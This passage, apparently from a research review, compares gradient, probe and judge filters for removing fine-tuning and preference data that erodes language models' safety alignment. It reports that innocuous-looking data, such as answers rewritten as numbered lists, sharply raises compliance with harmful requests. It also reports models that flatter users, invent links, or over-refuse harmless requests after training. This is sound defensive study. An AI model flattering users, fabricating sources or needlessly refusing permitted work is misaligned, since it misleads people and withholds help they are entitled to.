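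If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of the dataset, and chance determined almost three-quarters of what it removed at the 20% level. That would explain why its result at that level was so close to that of random removal. When each method removed only 5% or 10%, the results of the judge and the gradient filter were too close to tell apart. The gradient filter's advantage is that it could still find harmful examples after the judge had no suspicious ones left to remove.

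Removing 40% of the data undid the benefit entirely, perhaps because the filter also removes useful safety data. When the filter removed 20% of the data, it cut about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training. One removed example was a one-sentence refusal of a criminal request, while the filter kept a longer refusal that offered a legal alternative. A stricter filter would probably remove more refusals.

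No single removal fraction will suit every dataset. For Llama, removing 20% worked best of the five settings, but they were compared on the same test that produced the main result, so the advantage of 20% may be slightly overstated. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example for hidden harmfulness and uses an adaptive algorithm to set the cutoff, rather than fixing the fraction in advance. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded less than 6% of the time across several tasks and levels of harmful data.

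### What to compare the gradients with

A refusal can have a similar gradient to an unsafe answer simply because both discuss the same crime. He and colleagues address this by comparing each example with safe answers as well as harmful ones:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the example's gradient, computed from the first ten tokens of the answer and scaled to length 1. The vector g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of safe answers to the same ten requests. Using the same requests largely cancels out the effect of their topic.

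Suppose each gradient has just two components, one for the topic of crime and one for compliance. Gradients for the harmful answers average 1 for topic and 0.2 for compliance, and those for the safe answers average 1 and −0.2. A refusal in the training data has a gradient of (1, −0.2), and a harmless list has a gradient of (0, 0.5).

| Training example | Similarity to harmful answers | Two-sided score |
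|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a criminal request | 0.96 | −0.08 |
| Harmless list | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two-sided rule removes the list and keeps the refusal, while a filter based only on harmful answers would do the opposite. A developer would want the two-sided result if the list makes the model more compliant.

On Alpaca, as described earlier, the ranking worked only with the safe answers included. On Dolly, leaving them out reversed the ranking. Training on the top 100 examples produced a compliance rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the bottom 100. With the safe answers included, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%.

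It is therefore surprising that SafeTulu, which uses only unsafe answers, did better than the two-sided rule in all four models. But the two methods also differed in other ways. SafeTulu used gradients from the entire answer and compared each example with the closest cluster of unsafe answers. For the two-sided rule, Reddy and colleagues averaged over every SafeRLHF prompt with both a safe and an unsafe answer, whereas He and colleagues had taken their ten harmful answers from a single category and suspected that averaging over many categories would add noise. A two-sided version of SafeTulu with clusters would be a fairer test and might also keep more of the refusals.

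The two-sided rule can also select examples that don't teach much. He and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 100 school maths problems at a time. Random problems raised compliance with harmful requests to 41.0%, while the problems with the lowest scores raised it to only 19.4%. He and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%, but the original model already scored 18.4%, so the low-scoring problems produced less than a third of the improvement that random ones did. These differences are small enough to be noise. If they are real, the filter may have protected the model partly by limiting what it learned, which would make the filter less useful.

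*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses no target answers and filters by gradient size instead. Its method first drops examples with a very low or very high loss, then keeps the ones whose gradient norms are closest to the median. The paper argues that examples with moderate gradients are enough to teach the task, while those with large gradients undo the model's alignment.

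Filtering out high-gradient examples is the most direct application of the idea that outliers cause the harm. It could plausibly preserve a value the model already has, since large gradients often come from answers that contradict the model's current behavior, such as the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues studied. But a filter based on gradient size can't distinguish an example that would make an honest model dishonest from one that would correct a dishonest model.

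For values other than refusal, the hard part may be writing good target answers. A filter for flattery would need flattering and candid answers to the same questions, matched in length and tone. Reddy and colleagues suggest using sycophantic answers as a target, but they tested only general safety.

### When reading the data works better

Content filters work best when bad examples are easy to recognise. In the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations described earlier, Rosser and Lee eliminated misalignment by screening every example with a judge model, while filtering with EK-FAC was barely better than removing examples at random.

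EK-FAC removed 71% of the risky advice, while the judge removed 97%. A filter has to catch nearly all the risky examples when thousands of them teach the same lesson, and the ones EK-FAC missed still made up 29% of the remaining data.

A judge can't identify damaging examples that look harmless. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. After training on the lists, the model complied with 55.5% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on the original answers. No sensible content filter would remove a numbered list, but the new format changes how answers begin, which affects the gradients of the first few tokens.

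Gradients therefore have an advantage when the harm comes from how an example changes the model rather than from its content. Even then, a filter has to be able to identify harmful examples individually. No kind of filter that Rosser and Lee tried worked on the broad assistant traits in OLMo 3, and the number lists that taught a model to speak German did so only in combination with clean data.

### Filtering preference data with a probe

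Goodfire compared a probe, a judge and gradients on OLMo 2's preference data, which nobody had deliberately poisoned. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused if they also included a formatting instruction.

They built the probe from 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the internal activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour. For every preference pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

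Removing the probe's top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs gave the 63% reduction mentioned earlier, more than using gradients or the judge. The probe also cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. But gradients and the judge did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed, so the probe isn't necessarily best at finding the worst examples.

Swapping the labels on the same 30,000 pairs, many of which seemed to be mislabelled, reduced the behaviour by 78%, more than removing them did. The DPO formula helps explain this, because swapping a pair's labels at the start of training exactly reverses its gradient. If a pair pushes the model towards compliance by 1, deleting it lowers the total push towards compliance by 1, while swapping its labels lowers it by 2.

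*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) points out that swapping beat deletion only for the largest of the three sets of pairs Goodfire tried. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's maths score, and both methods made it refuse harmless requests a little more often. A swap helps only if the original label was wrong. If both answers were acceptable, or the pair was about something else, swapping teaches the model a new mistake.

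Goodfire also removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data, which reduced the behaviour by 84%. If each model wrote the same number of answers, that would mean removing over a third of the pairs, so the result isn't comparable with the 63% reduction from removing 8%. The 84% was also the best result from several ways of choosing the four models.

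Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* extends this work to other behaviours. It examines which concepts a model represents when it processes each preference pair, and uses them to predict what DPO will strengthen or weaken. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. On a dataset of about 260,000 pairs, the researchers could prevent safety loss while keeping most of the general performance gains.

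Two other problems were harder to fix. After DPO, the model invented web links when users asked about sensitive topics, and it praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced both behaviours. Finding the pairs responsible for the flattery wasn't enough to remove it.

### Rewriting answers instead of deleting them

In the experiments by Luo and colleagues described earlier, rewriting influential answers had much larger and more consistent effects than deleting them or doubling their weight. Comparing the gradients helps explain why.

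Suppose an example asks a question that nobody can answer, and its original answer is a confident guess. If g_old is the gradient of that answer and g_new is the gradient of "I can't determine that", the interventions change the total gradient by

deletion: −g_old
doubling the weight: +g_old
rewriting: g_new − g_old

If the guess pushes the model away from admitting ignorance by 0.1, deleting it changes the total by only 0.1. Rewriting it as an answer that pushes the model towards admitting ignorance by 1 changes the total by 1.1. A large effect from rewriting therefore doesn't mean the original answer had much influence.

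The choice of examples still mattered. Rewriting answers at one end of the influence ranking raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 63.3%, while rewriting random examples raised it to 50.2%. However, the model also declined to answer more questions it should have answered.

Luo and colleagues then tried other ways of choosing which answers to rewrite, using a smaller OLMo 2 model. Selection by EK-FAC had the largest and most lasting effect, while most of the alternatives, including gradient norm, had effects much closer to that of random selection. This is one of the few direct tests of whether gradient size identifies the examples that matter for a behaviour, and it is evidence against the view that the examples with the largest gradients matter most. However, it tested which answers would have the most effect if rewritten, and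 these may not be the answers that did the most to shape the original model.

Rewriting answers to encourage refusal was riskier. On one set of harmful prompts, the model's safety score rose from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged at 0.795. But its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252, a drop that a developer would have missed by measuring only how often the model refused harmful requests.

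*Correct, Don't Delete* recommends comparing deletion, paraphrase and correction on the same examples. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the lesson, so this comparison would show whether the improvement comes from the corrected content or just from new text. Luo and colleagues drew their replacements from fixed pools of general statements, so it remains partly unclear which of the two explains the improvement.

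### Training against toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues go further than rewriting and train the model to avoid selected tokens. They first tried ordinary filtering. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, estimated how much each document contributed to toxic completions, then removed the most influential documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by about a third, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

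They then made three changes. They subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions, much as He and colleagues subtract similarity to safe answers. They scored individual tokens, since a long document may contain only one toxic phrase. And for the selected tokens, about 2% of the total, they reversed the sign of the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(toxic tokens)

The table shows how often the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

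| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% |
| Removing text with listed words | 39.0% |
| Removing text that a classifier rated toxic | 30.4% |
| DPO | 33.0% |
| IF-GUIDE | 5.4% |

The model's accuracy on a word-prediction test fell only from 45.0% to 43.3%. But the method changes both how tokens are selected and how they are used, so these figures don't show how much the influence scores contributed. Applying the same penalty to text chosen by the toxicity classifier would help separate the two effects.

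Reversing the loss also creates outliers by design. In ordinary training, a token's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict it. With the sign reversed, training lowers the token's probability, so the gradient grows towards its maximum. The selected 2% of tokens therefore keep a strong influence on the model's updates throughout training. This shows that developers can use a small part of the data to change a disposition, but not that the same tokens have as much influence in ordinary training.

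### Whose gradients to use

Computing gradients with a small model takes far less compute, and several filters have worked this way. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would have taken Coalson and colleagues 145 hours on one GPU. Using the 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic cut this to 7.5 hours, and the scores remained effective for larger models. Reddy and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to filter data for models from three families. Luo and colleagues found that rankings from a 1-billion-parameter model generally beat random selection for choosing which data to rewrite for three other models.

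These results seem to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that models differ considerably in which bad advice influences them most. The difference may come from how specific the ranking has to be. Much the same answers may encourage compliance in different models, while the link between bad career advice and broad misalignment may depend on what each model has already learned.

In Reddy and colleagues' insecure-code experiments, gradients taken from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before any insecure-code training were no better than chance at linking insecure code to harmful answers (AUC 0.507). The AUC rose to 0.590 at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. However, a model about the size of the smallest one was good enough to build SafeTulu. A developer should therefore check that a small model's ranking works on the final model before relying on it, especially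 if the harmful behaviour is far from the training topic.

### Comparing with random removal

SafeTulu's benefit looks different when the baseline is random removal instead of the full dataset. Removing random examples made the Qwen model comply more often, so the gradient filter's advantage was 15 points instead of the 10.7 measured against the full dataset. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random removal alone lowered compliance from 11.7% to 9.7%, which accounts for 2 points of the filter's 4.7-point reduction.

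A fair test of a data filter compares it with removing exactly the same number of examples at random. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses predictions of how training data will change a model to guide a content filter. On 1,000 ordinary conversations, the filtered data added less misalignment than a random half of the conversations did, in all four models tested. Compared with a random subset of the same size as the filtered data, the results were mixed. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from how many examples remained rather than which ones the filter chose.
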